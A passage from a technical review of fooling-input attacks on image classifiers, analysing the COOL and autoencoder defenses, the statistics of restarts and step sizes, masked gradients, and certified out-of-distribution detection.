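$$a_i - a_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h + (b_i - b_j),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the two units. Sigmoid units keep every entry of $h$ between 0 and 1, which limits how far the two logits can drift apart. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so a strange input can push the ten logits much further apart, and COOL's score collapses when they separate by even a few tenths.

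The theorem of Hein and colleagues also supports this. Far from the data, a ReLU network's softmax almost always assigns nearly all the probability to one output unit. In a COOL network, the other nine units for the same class then get almost none, so the product of the ten outputs is close to zero. The property that makes ordinary ReLU classifiers overconfident could therefore make COOL reject the same inputs. Pixel limits may keep the attacker too close to the data for this to matter much. Settling this would require measuring the spread of the ten logits during an attack.

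However, the retest doesn't reproduce the earlier results. Switching to sigmoid units raised COOL's rate from 4.5% to 95.5%, overshooting the 47% reported in 2016. It also moved the ordinary network's results further from the 2016 figures. Kardan and Stanley's ordinary network was fooled in every trial, after fewer than 13 updates on average, while Spigler's sigmoid version was not fooled in 18 trials and took an average of 519 updates to fool in the rest.

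Spigler lists two other differences that may have contributed. The newer networks had more convolutional filters (32 and 64 in the two layers, against 20 and 50), and they trained for a fixed 100 passes, whereas Kardan and Stanley used early stopping with a limit of 200. Training length could plausibly matter for COOL, because its units receive equal targets throughout and may grow more alike the longer they train.

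The generator's optimizer may also explain the difference in results, but neither paper makes clear which one was used. With Adam at the published learning rate, 13 updates can move a mid-grey pixel by only about 0.013. For changes that small to turn a ten-way tie into 99% confidence, the logit gap would need a slope of almost 0.7 for every one of the 784 pixels. Kardan and Stanley's network may have been that sensitive, but it seems more likely that their generator took larger steps than Spigler's.

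It is hard to give COOL a single fooling rate. The published rates at the same threshold are 4.5%, 47% and 95.5%, and the difference between the lowest and highest comes from changing the hidden units. The autoencoder model's rate was 0% with both kinds of hidden unit, so its result is more consistent, but only for an attack that did not account for the model's score.

### Fashion-MNIST

Spigler also ran the comparison on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. At the 99% threshold, the ordinary network's fooling rate and the defenses' thresholded accuracy were both much lower than on MNIST.

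| Measure at the 99% threshold | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate, ordinary network | 99% | 30.5% |
| Thresholded accuracy, COOL | 93.54% | About 65% |
| Thresholded accuracy, autoencoder | 96.8% | About 65% |

In the first row, the network trained on clothes may look much safer than the one trained on digits simply because it is less confident about everything. Several clothing classes, such as shirts, coats and pullovers, look alike at 28 by 28 pixels, so a sensible classifier should often be unsure which of them it has received. A fixed threshold of 99% then excludes correct answers as well as fooling inputs.

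Every Fashion-MNIST model was also trained with an L2 penalty of strength 10, a term in the loss that grows with the squares of the weights. The main MNIST models had no such penalty. The penalty favors smaller weights, which generally mean smaller gaps between logits. If one class has 99% confidence and the other nine are tied, multiplying every logit by 0.7 reduces that confidence to 92.8% without changing the label. A fooling input would then fail at the 99% threshold but still succeed at 90%.

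In Spigler's MNIST experiments, adding a penalty of the same strength to the autoencoder model lowered its thresholded accuracy from 96.8% to 87.84%. The penalty may therefore explain a good part of the fall to 65%, and the harder images may explain the rest. Because the dataset and the penalty changed together, we can't tell from the two benchmarks how much each contributed to the ordinary network's lower fooling rate.

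With the defenses and a 99% threshold, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was only 65%, so about 3,500 of the 10,000 test images were either misclassified or rejected. The autoencoder's accuracy was this low even though its setting of $\alpha$ was more lenient than the one for MNIST. A low fooling rate at that accuracy is much less impressive than the zero fooling rates on MNIST, where the same defense still accepted 96.8% of real images.

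These figures come from the preprint of Spigler's paper. The abstract of the 2019 journal version mentions both datasets but gives no fooling rates, so the figures can't be checked against it. It also says the score uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error, while Spigler's other abstract for the paper refers to finding local maxima of the training distribution. The role of the curvature factor may have changed between versions, so it would be worth comparing the two formulas before trying to reproduce the defense.

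## Random restarts, learning rate and update budget

The fooling rates of 4.5% for COOL and 0% for the autoencoder model come from searches with 20 trials per class, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a budget of 10,000 updates. Other settings could give different rates for the same networks.

### What a restart changes

Nothing in a trial is random after the generator's starting weights and input $z$ are set, so the same start always leads to the same result. A restart changes the first image and slightly changes the step size, which depends on the length of $z$.

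Standard initialization keeps these first images close together. Glorot initialization gives each weight a variance of $2/(784+784) = 1/784$. With zero biases and a fixed $z$, each pre-activation is a sum of 784 random terms, so it is roughly normal, with variance

$$\text{Var}(u_i) = \frac{\|z\|^2}{784} \approx \frac{261}{784} \approx \frac13 .$$

The pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.577, so about 95% of them lie between −1.13 and 1.13. The sigmoid turns those limits into pixel values of 0.24 and 0.76. A new $z$ has almost the same length and moves these limits by only about 0.003, so every trial starts from grey noise.

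The pixels of a starting image have a standard deviation of about 0.134. Two independent starting images are therefore about 5.3 units apart, compared with 11.4 for two images of uniform noise and 28 for opposite corners of the cube. The average brightness of a starting image is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51, while MNIST digits average about 0.13.

The starts would be even more alike if an attacker redrew only $z$ and kept the starting weights, with a correlation of about $196/261 = 0.75$ between the pre-activations of two starts. Spigler mentions different random inputs for the 20 trials but doesn't say whether each trial also had new weights.

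A wider set of starts would vary contrast, brightness and pattern:

- Tripling the starting weights spreads 95% of the pixels between 0.03 and 0.97, which is close to uniform noise. Multiplying them by ten would be too much, since over 40% of the pixels would start above 0.99 or below 0.01, where the sigmoid is almost flat.
- Setting every bias to −2 gives a dark image, with most pixels between 0.04 and 0.30. Drawing this offset at random for each trial would cover everything from dark to bright.
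- Drawing a 7 by 7 grid of random biases and enlarging it to 28 by 28 gives large blotches instead of fine noise.

Neither Spigler nor Kardan and Stanley report trying such starts, so it's unclear how much they would raise the fooling rates.

### One success in one trial, or in any of twenty

The published fooling rate is the chance that a single trial succeeds. An attacker who needs one image for a given class can keep restarting, and cares more about the chance that at least one trial succeeds. If every trial succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

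$$1-(1-p)^{20}.$$

For COOL's 4.5% rate, the formula gives $1 - 0.955^{20} \approx 60\%$, so a network that looks well protected in single trials would be fooled for about six classes in ten over 20 trials. At the 90% threshold, where COOL's rate was 34.5%, the formula gives 99.98%.

Tests with adversarial examples usually count an attack as successful if any restart succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, runs three restarts for each image and keeps the worst case. A fooling rate averaged over trials will look lower than one counted this way, even if the attacks are equally strong.

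The 60% figure is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that all classes are equally easy to fool. Kardan and Stanley's results contradict this. All 20 attempts to fool their COOL network for the digit 1 failed. If every digit had shared the network's overall fooling rate of 47%, the chance of this would have been about 3 in a million.

If success rates differ between classes, an attacker can expect to fool fewer classes for the same average rate. Suppose five classes have a rate of 9% and the other five have a rate of zero. The average is still 4.5%, but the expected share of classes with at least one success in 20 attempts falls from 60% to 42%. If one class has a rate of 45% and the rest have zero, the share is 10%. The paper doesn't break down Spigler's nine successes by digit, so they could have come from one digit or from nine.

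The trials also lack the independence the formula requires. They all attack the same trained network, use the same step size and start from similar grey noise. If one trial fails because the class is hard to reach from its starting point, the next will probably fail for the same reason. Restarts that reuse the generator's starting weights would be even less independent.

### What zero successes can rule out

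If a trial succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of no success in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Result | Compatible success rate per trial |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | Up to 14% |
| 0 of 200 | Up to 1.5% |
| 0 of 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |
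| 9 of 200 | About 2% to 8% |

The autoencoder model's result of 0 successes in 200 trials is compatible with an attack that succeeds once in every 67 trials. Each class had only 20 trials, so the success rate for any single class could be as high as 14%. The same bound applies to the digit 1 in Kardan and Stanley's experiment, so 20 trials without a success do not show that fooling is impossible for that digit.

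These bounds account only for chance variation between trials that use the same network, kind of start, learning rate and update budget. A better learning rate could raise the success rate far above them.

### Why the budget means little without the step size

How far 10,000 updates can move the image depends on the size of each update. With Adam at the published learning rate, each pre-activation can move by about 39 over the full budget, enough to turn any pixel from black to white. Plain gradient descent isn't guaranteed to be able to move that far, because each step is proportional to the gradient.

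Suppose again that the logit gap has a slope of $s$ or $-s$ with respect to every pixel. One update of plain gradient descent then widens the gap by about

$$\eta\,(\|z\|^2+1)\cdot 784\, s^2\,(1-p_t)\,\big[x(1-x)\big]^2 .$$

The attack's speed depends on the square of the slope, so halving the slope makes the attack take about four times as long. The table gives the result of 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00001, starting from mid-grey with ten classes tied.

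| Slope per pixel | Change in each pixel, on the scale of 0 to 255 | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 7 | 15% |
| 0.05 | 15 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 98% |

In the first row, the trial uses its whole budget, and most pixels still round to their original values. The classifier might respond more strongly to inputs a little further away, but the search never reaches them. Saturated sigmoid units in the classifier's hidden layers can create flat regions like this, where the response barely changes with the input.

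In the second row, the failure comes only from the search. Under these assumptions, moving every pixel by 0.28 in the right direction would give 90% confidence, so a fooling input exists well inside the legal range. Plain descent would need more than 250,000 updates to reach it, while Adam would need about 700 at the same learning rate. With a learning rate 100 times larger, plain descent could finish within 10,000 updates.

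The last row passes a 90% threshold after about 2,600 updates but would need roughly 20,000 to pass 99%, because the steps shrink as confidence rises. A budget that is more than enough for the 90% threshold can therefore be too small for 99%.

### Spigler's learning-rate test

Spigler tested the effect of step size by raising the generator's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001, the rate used to train the classifiers. The test used the MNIST networks with ReLU units and a 90% threshold.

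| Model | Fooling rate at 0.00001 | Average updates | Fooling rate at 0.001 | Average updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 63.5 | 100% | 2.66 |
| COOL | 34.5% | 238.8 | 56.5% | 878.3 |
| Autoencoder | 0% | – | 0% | – |

COOL's successes rose from 69 to 113 out of 200. Chance differences between random starts would rarely produce an increase that large, so the search itself probably caused many of the original failures. The order of the three models stayed the same, which supports Spigler's comparison more than it supports any of the individual percentages.

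The ordinary network's steps were nominally 100 times larger, but it needed only about 24 times fewer updates. A large step may overshoot and need correcting where smaller steps can follow the gradient as it changes direction. Dividing an update budget by the ratio of the learning rates is therefore risky.

Spigler reports no test of a larger step at the 99% threshold, where COOL's 4.5% was measured. That figure may well be too low, since a larger step produced many more fooling inputs at 90%. Spigler tried only two learning rates, which doesn't show that 0.001 was the best for attacking COOL.

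The autoencoder's result held under the faster attack, but the generator's loss still did not include the autoencoder score. The separate attack on the corrected outputs appears from the paper to have used the original learning rate. Its few successful trials took 5,470.8 updates on average, over half the budget, which suggests that a longer run could find more successes.

### Averages that leave out failures

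COOL's average number of updates rose from 238.8 to 878.3 when the attack got stronger. The averages exclude failures, and the stronger attack turned some of those failures into slow successes, so the increase doesn't show that the larger learning rate made COOL harder to fool. If the original 69 successes had kept their average of 238.8, the 44 additional ones would have needed about 1,880 updates each to produce the new average.

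A better measure of the updates needed per success is the total number of updates in all trials, including 10,000 for each failure, divided by the number of successes.

| COOL network | Learning rate | Successes in 200 | Average, successes only | Total updates per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 90% threshold | 0.00001 | 69 | 238.8 | 19,200 |
| ReLU, 90% threshold | 0.001 | 113 | 878.3 | 8,600 |
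| ReLU, 99% threshold | 0.00001 | 9 | 313.4 | 212,500 |
| Sigmoid, 99% threshold | 0.00001 | 191 | 2,203.9 | 2,700 |

By this measure, fooling COOL took less than half as many updates with the larger learning rate. The last two rows show a bigger reversal: the average over successes makes the ReLU version look about seven times easier to fool than the sigmoid version, but an attacker would need almost 80 times as many updates per success to fool the ReLU version.

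The total still depends on the budget, because the total would be lower if unsuccessful trials were stopped earlier. Plotting the share of trials that have succeeded after each number of updates avoids this problem, and also shows whether trials were still succeeding when the budget ran out.

### Convergence checks

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommended that researchers testing defenses against adversarial examples plot attack success against the number of iterations until the curve levels off, then double the number to check that success doesn't rise. They noted that the number of iterations an attack needs is generally inversely proportional to its step size. They also advised testing random starting points at least once, and reported that ten or more had worked well in earlier research.

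They saw little reason to stop early, since few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Most attacks on photographs converged within 1,000, but one case needed a million. Neither of the papers on the fooling generator reports doubling the budget of 10,000, although it sounds large by comparison.

The generator does worse on another of their checks. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should eventually succeed every time, if only by producing a real member of the target class. The generator has no such limit, and COOL accepted most real test digits even at the 99% threshold, so acceptable images existed and a failed trial means the search didn't find one.

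More recent papers often run some of these checks but don't always interpret them the same way. *MemLoss* (2025) raises the number of steps and the number of restarts separately and finds only a slight drop in the defended network's accuracy, which suggests that the attack had nearly levelled off. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), accuracy keeps falling as the attack goes from 10 to 100 steps. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that the gradients are informative, but the continued fall also means that the attack hadn't levelled off and that more steps might lower the accuracy further.

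If the steps are too small, a long attack can even be weaker than a short one. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tests classifiers that detect phishing sites and network intrusions, using ten attack steps of various sizes. On the intrusion data, the classifier's average accuracy was 77.6% after ten steps of 0.005, compared with 71.3% after a single full-size step and 67.4% after ten steps of 0.1. The paper attributes the weaker attack to repeated clipping, but a simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.005 can move a feature by at most 0.05, while the test allowed changes of up to 0.30.

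Attacks on photographs often avoid this problem by tying the step size to the permitted change. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses 20 steps, each a quarter of the largest change allowed to a pixel. The steps add up to five times that limit, enough to cross the permitted range twice. The same check for a fooling attack compares the distance its pixels could travel with the full range from 0 to 1.

### Dividing a budget between steps and restarts

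Restarts use computing time that could go to longer runs. To compare attacks fairly, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (*AttackBench*, 2024) counted every forward and backward pass through the target network and stopped each attack after 2,000 passes per image. An attack that uses one forward and one backward pass per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. They tested 102 implementations of attacks that seek small changes to photographs, and scored each by how close it came to the best result from any of them.

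APGD, a popular attack, scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in another software library. The library's version scored lower because it ran five random starts instead of one, which used up its fixed budget of passes before it could search for smaller changes.

Cinà and colleagues also found that none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all rescaled the gradient so that its original size no longer determined the size of the step. Plain gradient descent on the generator uses a fixed step size and doesn't rescale the gradient, which makes it vulnerable to the flat regions described above. Adam does rescale the gradient, but the leading attacks used it only occasionally.

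At two passes per update, a failed fooling trial of 10,000 updates uses 20,000 passes, ten times the AttackBench limit. Twenty failures for one class use 400,000. Spigler's experiments therefore probably lacked sufficient step size and variety of starts, not computing time.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm divide the budget among different attacks, restarts and runs aimed at particular classes. It repeatedly adds passes where they most improve the result per pass. For attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, restarts received 1,800 of 4,000 passes and 8,700 of 12,000. For attacks that limit the overall Euclidean distance, restarts received 4,000 of 12,000. Some attacks received 100 or 200 passes because running them longer rarely helped.

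The best split between restarts and updates per restart evidently depends on the problem, so there is no particular reason to expect 20 restarts of 10,000 updates to be right for fooling inputs. It is still sensible to start as in the first case, by running each trial until it levels off and then using the remaining updates for new restarts.

A fixed total of iterations can also distort comparisons when restarts leave too few steps for each run. *SDM* (2026) counts APGD's total iterations as restarts multiplied by steps, and uses five restarts for totals up to 100. At a total of 20, each run gets only four steps. The paper finds that APGD performs poorly at such small totals and levels off only after 500 iterations, but some of the early weakness may come from splitting the total across restarts.

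Standard packages remove some of these choices. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the popularity of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to its preset options, automatic convergence checks and variety. According to Scionis and colleagues, its drawback is that users can't adjust how much computation it uses. With 4,000 passes, compared with up to 7,566 for AutoAttack, their own combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defenses under the Euclidean limit.

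Adding restarts often changes how weak classifiers appear more than it changes their ranking. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compared rankings of 20 networks after one restart and after five, and found a rank correlation above 0.97. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three restarts raised the attack's success rates without changing which type of network was more vulnerable. Both papers study small changes to real inputs, where the starts already cover much of the permitted region. Grey noise covers very little of the cube, so these results are only weak evidence that a few restarts are enough to rank classifiers in fooling tests.

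### A protocol for a fooling test

A careful tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the fooling thresholds and record the share of real test images that pass each one.
2. Run five trials per class at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Measure how far the pixels move, and keep the rate that gives the most successes for the same number of passes.
3. Plot the loss for the failed trials. If it is still falling at the end, raise the budget. If it is flat and the image has hardly changed, try a larger step, Adam or a different start. If it is flat after a large change, the search is probably stuck, and new starts are a better use of the remaining passes.
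4. Double the budget until the number of successes stops rising.
5. Run at least 60 fresh trials per class with the chosen settings: 20 from ordinary grey noise, 20 with random contrast and brightness, and 20 from coarse blotches. No success in 60 would put the upper bound for that mixture of starts at about 5%.
6. Give every classifier the same number of passes, and count those through any added defense, such as an autoencoder.
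7. Feed each classifier 100,000 random images without training a generator. If plain noise passes for a class that the generator failed to reach, the generator's search is at fault.
8. Repeat the test on several networks trained from different random weights.
9. Show the successful images to people, and discard any that they recognize as the target class.
10. For each class, publish the number of successes with its 95% bounds, the success curve and the total number of passes per success. State the optimizer, learning rate, starting weights and distribution of $z$.

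With a budget of 10,000 updates, step 5 takes at most 12 million passes per network. A tester can speed this up by dropping the one-layer generator and optimizing the pre-activations directly, so that hundreds of trials can run in parallel as one batch of images.

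## What a failed or successful attack shows

In Spigler's main MNIST experiment, 200 trials produced no fooling input for the autoencoder model. That result shows that the network resists fooling only if four assumptions hold:

- Lowering the generator's loss also raises the score that decides success.
- Backpropagation through the network gives a usable gradient.
- The search takes large enough steps, for long enough, from varied starts.
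- No other attack would do better.

There is reason to doubt the search because it took small steps and started from uniformly grey inputs. The loss is a more serious problem because it left out the part of the network meant to stop the attack.

### A loss that ignores the defense

The autoencoder model's final score for the target class is the classifier's output $y_t$ times the autoencoder score $\tilde c$, so its negative logarithm has two parts:

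$$-\ln \tilde y_t = -\ln y_t - \ln \tilde c .$$

The generator minimized only the first part. Suppose that $\tilde c = e^{-3E}$, where $E$ is the mean squared reconstruction error per pixel, and that $E$ is 0.2 for a grey starting image. Then $\tilde c$ is 55%, and $E$ must fall about sixtyfold before the final score can pass 99%. If the generator raises $y_t$ to 99.99% without changing $E$, the trial stalls, and extra updates can succeed only by chance. Spigler acknowledges that this procedure favors defenses whose score depends on more than the classifier's output.

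Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss inconsistent if even a perfect optimizer could minimize it and still fail to produce a successful attack. They circumvented all thirteen published defenses they studied. Nearly all the papers proposing these defenses had tried an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defense, but the attacks were incomplete.

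Spigler also ran a direct attack, which computed the loss from the final scores. The table gives the fooling rates at the 99% threshold, with the average number of updates in brackets.

| Network | Loss from the classifier's outputs | Loss from the final scores |
|---|---|---|
| COOL | 4.5% (313.4) | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 0% | 1% (5,470.8) |

The generator fooled the autoencoder model in two trials and COOL in none, so these figures don't support Spigler's conclusion that the autoencoder model significantly outperforms the others even under direct attack. A fairer comparison uses each network's worst result, which is 4.5% (nine successes) for COOL and 1% (two successes) for the autoencoder model. This still favors the autoencoder model, but chance alone would produce such a gap about 6% of the time if the two networks were equally easy to fool.

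### Why COOL's zero looks suspicious

COOL's fooling rate fell from 4.5% to 0% under the direct attack, although a direct attack should be at least as strong as an indirect one. This is especially odd because, if the ten units keep their training targets, the direct loss $-\ln S$ (where $S$ is COOL's final score) differs from the original loss only by a constant and a factor of ten.

With Adam, the factor of ten cancels, so the two attacks would be the same experiment run twice, and all nine successes would fall in one of the two runs by chance only about once in 280 times. With plain gradient descent, the direct attack would be the original one with a learning rate ten times larger. Larger steps made COOL easier to fool at the 90% threshold, so the direct attack would probably succeed more often too.

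The attack probably failed because of a fault in the optimization, not because COOL resisted it. This is an inference, because Spigler doesn't write out either loss or say whether both tests used the same trained networks.

Multiplying ten small numbers could cause such a fault. If the target class starts with 5% of the total, shared equally among its ten units, each unit outputs 0.005 and $S$ is about $10^{-13}$. Programmers often avoid taking the logarithm of zero by replacing very small values with a floor such as $10^{-10}$. The program would then compute the logarithm of the floor, which is constant, so the gradient would be exactly zero and the generator's weights would never change. Adding the logarithms of the ten outputs avoids the problem, because 0.005 is far above the floor.

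Some software libraries also rescale a list of scores to add up to 1 before computing cross-entropy. A target score of $10^{-6}$ would then become almost 1 if every other class scored $10^{-12}$. The same rescaling would cancel $\tilde c$ from the autoencoder model's scores and silently turn the direct attack back into the original one. Anyone repeating the experiment can check for both faults by confirming that the gradients of the two COOL losses at the same image point in the same direction.

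### Masked gradients

A defense masks its gradients when it gives an attacker no useful direction to follow, even though inputs that fool the classifier exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three causes: steps with missing or wrong derivatives (including numerical errors), randomness in the defense, and gradients that vanish or explode over a long computation. They examined nine defenses from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

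One defense that Tramèr and colleagues broke combines many outputs, as COOL does. It trains several classifiers, each on a different yes-or-no question about the class, and picks the class whose correct answers best match the classifiers' answers. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% accuracy for changes of up to 0.5, which should have been a warning, because an attacker with that much freedom can turn every image the same flat grey, and then no classifier can do better than chance.

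The code passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, a sequence very prone to rounding errors. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same trained classifiers but removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used a different loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five starts per class, brought it below 5%.

Spigler's defense may also contain a masked gradient. Its curvature factor, $\Gamma$, depends on how strongly each reconstructed pixel responds to the matching input pixel. If the autoencoder has only ReLU units and linear steps, these responses are constant within each linear piece and jump at the boundaries. Backpropagation then gives $\Gamma$ a gradient of zero, even where $\Gamma$ lowers the score. Spigler doesn't specify the decoder's output function, and a sigmoid there would restore some gradient. Athalye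 and colleagues handle steps like this by running the real function forwards and computing the gradient from a smooth approximation of it.

Flat regions are a particular risk with inputs unlike the training data. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, note that every unit in a ReLU layer can receive a negative value there, which makes all the gradients zero. An accurate classifier is unlikely to be this flat around real images of its own classes. To avoid greatly overestimating robustness, Bitterwolf and colleagues needed several restarts and, for some networks, also images made by attacking other networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, used varied starts and optimized the final score directly. They found two published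 defenses to be much less robust than earlier work had claimed.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking that a tester could look for in COOL: a single large step beats many small ones, random sampling finds inputs that gradient descent misses, or an attack without gradients beats one that uses them. A direct attack that does worse than an indirect one is also a sign of masking.

### An attack through the hidden layer

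A different attack might distinguish the two defenses more clearly. Tramèr and colleagues sometimes take a real image of the target class and search for an input that produces the same values in a hidden layer. Spigler's COOL layer receives only the 400 values of the last hidden layer. An unrecognizable image that produced the same 400 values as a real 3 would therefore get the same score, and the attacker would not have to balance ten outputs.

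This attack should achieve less against the autoencoder model. The decoder works from the same 400 values, so it would output its reconstruction of the 3, and the unrecognizable image would fail because of its large reconstruction error. An image passes only if it is close to something the decoder can produce. That is a better reason to trust this defense than 200 failed attacks that used the wrong loss. It isn't a guarantee, because the decoder may be able to produce things other than digits, as the two successful direct attacks suggest. Spigler doesn't report trying the hidden-layer attack on either network.

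### Successful attacks that fool nobody

A successful attack can be as misleading as a failed one. Spigler repeated the direct attack on an autoencoder model trained with a strong L2 penalty on its weights. Every trial passed the threshold, after 6,500.3 updates on average, but the images closely resembled real digits. If the target class is 3 and the generator draws a legible 3, accepting the image is correct. Spigler therefore did not count these images as fooling inputs and took them as a sign that the model had learned a tight boundary around the digits. However, the penalty also lowered the model's thresholded accuracy.

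A program that checks only confidence would report a fooling rate of 100% for the penalized network and 1% for the version without the penalty. The penalized network's result is more reassuring, because the search worked every time and led to digits. Without the penalty, the search failed in 198 of 200 trials even though nearly every real digit would have passed the check, so those failures are weak evidence of what a better search would find. The penalized network could still accept unrecognizable inputs that the generator never reached from its grey starts.

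A fooling test therefore needs two figures: how many trials pass the threshold, and how many of the resulting images people fail to recognize. Suppose 180 of 200 trials pass, and people recognize the target digit in 171 of those images but see no digit in the other nine. The true fooling rate is then 4.5%. This is the same as COOL's rate in the main test, but here the search clearly works, because 180 trials pass.

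### Who decides what is recognizable

Kardan and Stanley judged their own images by eye, as did Spigler. This is reasonable for obvious static, but an author who knows the target class is 3 may see a 3 in a smear. A list of possible labels has a similar effect on people looking at fooling images. Better judges would not know the target, would see the images mixed with real digits and plain noise, and could answer "no digit".

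Measuring the distance to the nearest real digit can't replace these judges. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that changing 25 pixels of an MNIST image is enough to change the label people give it. Yet a photographic negative of a 3 differs from the original at almost every pixel and is still easy to read.

The training method affects how closely a classifier's confidence follows recognizability. Adversarial training teaches a network using inputs that an attack has produced. Hein and colleagues' retraining against high-confidence noise, described earlier, is a version of this for inputs outside the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues adapted that method, trained digit classifiers on a large collection of unrelated images, and tested them on handwritten letters, which none had seen. An ordinary network's confidence on the letters averaged 91.5%. Adversarial training lowered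 this to 75.0%, and their own method, which trains on proven limits instead of attacks, lowered it to 27.1%.

Their network still had an average confidence of 98.4% on real digits. The letters that received high confidence mostly looked clearly like the corresponding digit, and people also sometimes confuse an "l" with a 1. This suggests that an attack on such a network would have to produce more digit-like images. The evidence is indirect, since the letters were not produced by an attack, and the adversarially trained network remained far too confident.

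### What a certificate adds

The highest confidence an attack finds in a region of inputs is a lower bound on the classifier's maximum confidence there. A certificate proves an upper bound. The maximum lies between the two bounds, so if they are close, a stronger attack could find only slightly higher confidence.

Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate their limits by interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel with a range and carries the ranges through the network. Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - x_2$ and both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output is at most $2(0.6) - 0.4 = 0.8$ and at least $2(0.4) - 0.6 = 0.2$. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on each gap between two logits. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed any other by more than 1, confidence is at most

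$$\frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-1}} = 23.2\% .$$

The limits are valid but can be loose, because the method ignores that a pixel can't be at the top and bottom of its range at once. Training tightens them by lowering the proven limits on images outside the known classes.

Their MNIST network classified 98.7% of digits correctly, compared with 99.4% for an ordinary network. The table shows how well its confidence separated digits from other images when an attacker could change each pixel of the other images by up to 0.3. Each figure is the share of random pairs of a digit and another image in which the digit gets the higher confidence, so guessing would give 50%.

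| Other images | Unaltered | After the attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Greyscale photographs | 100% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Clothing | 100% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

For clothing, the true worst case lies between 78.0% and 96.5%. For letters, the guarantee is nearly useless, and the attack shows that separation really is poor.

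Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, had earlier certified regions around uniform noise, which is closer to where a fooling attack begins. They combined the classifier with two density estimates, one for the training images and one for a broad collection of other images. Where the second density is much larger than the first, the final output approaches equal probability for every class. With ten classes, keeping confidence at or below 11% requires the second density to be at least 89 times the first throughout the region.

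Inside these regions, they attacked several networks from 200 noise images, with 500 steps and 50 restarts each. An attack succeeded if the network's confidence rose above its median for real images. On MNIST, the attack succeeded for every noise image against an ordinary network and for none against the certified one. The certified network's error rate on real digits was 0.6%, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary network. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that these guarantees became meaningless for images of other objects when the attacker could change every pixel by a fixed amount.

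Meinke and colleagues obtained a certificate without restricting the main classifier. A small second network estimates the probability $q$ that an image belongs to the training distribution, and the final score for class $i$ is

$$q\,y_i + \frac{1-q}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. This is close to Spigler's multiplication by an autoencoder score, except that interval bounds give a proven maximum for $q$ around each image. With ten classes, a maximum of 0.2 limits confidence to 28%, and no input can pass a 99% threshold unless $q$ is at least 0.989.

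The extra network barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 (94.99%, against 95.01% for an ordinary classifier). The method also worked on larger photographs of nine types of animal, where it guaranteed 57.5% separation from flowers and 67.4% from aircraft. In all of Meinke and colleagues' tests, no attack could have lowered the measured separation by more than another 1.4 percentage points. However, these guarantees cover changes of only 0.01 per pixel. Meinke and colleagues also report that no method of the time, including theirs, could give a useful limit on how many altered outside images pass a fixed confidence threshold, the kind a fooling test uses.

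Later methods need less retraining but have drawbacks. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies regions defined by Euclidean distance for any network architecture without additional training. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) covers the related problem of detecting adversarial examples. In a CIFAR-10 test with changes of up to 1.5/255 per pixel, its detector caught 99.5% of adversarial examples but also flagged 80% of normal images. For networks that use attention, its guarantee holds only if an estimate of the network's sensitivity is high enough.

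None of these certificates covers every image a fooling generator can produce. A region of ±0.3 around a mid-grey image allows pixel values from 0.2 to 0.8. It fills about $10^{-174}$ of the volume of the cube of legal images, and an image falls outside it as soon as one pixel passes 0.8. Widening the region to ±0.5 would cover the whole cube, including every legible digit, so a useful classifier could not have low confidence throughout. A proof that a network has no fooling inputs would have to exclude the images that people can recognize, and no formula defines that set.

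## Other searches for fooling inputs, and results on ImageNet

The fooling generator network needs the target network's gradients, and its published fooling rates come from small greyscale images in ten classes. Researchers have also found fooling inputs by evolving images, by taking gradient steps from noise, and by changing a few pixels of a blank picture. Several of these searches need only the classifier's scores, and some have fooled classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

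### Breeding images

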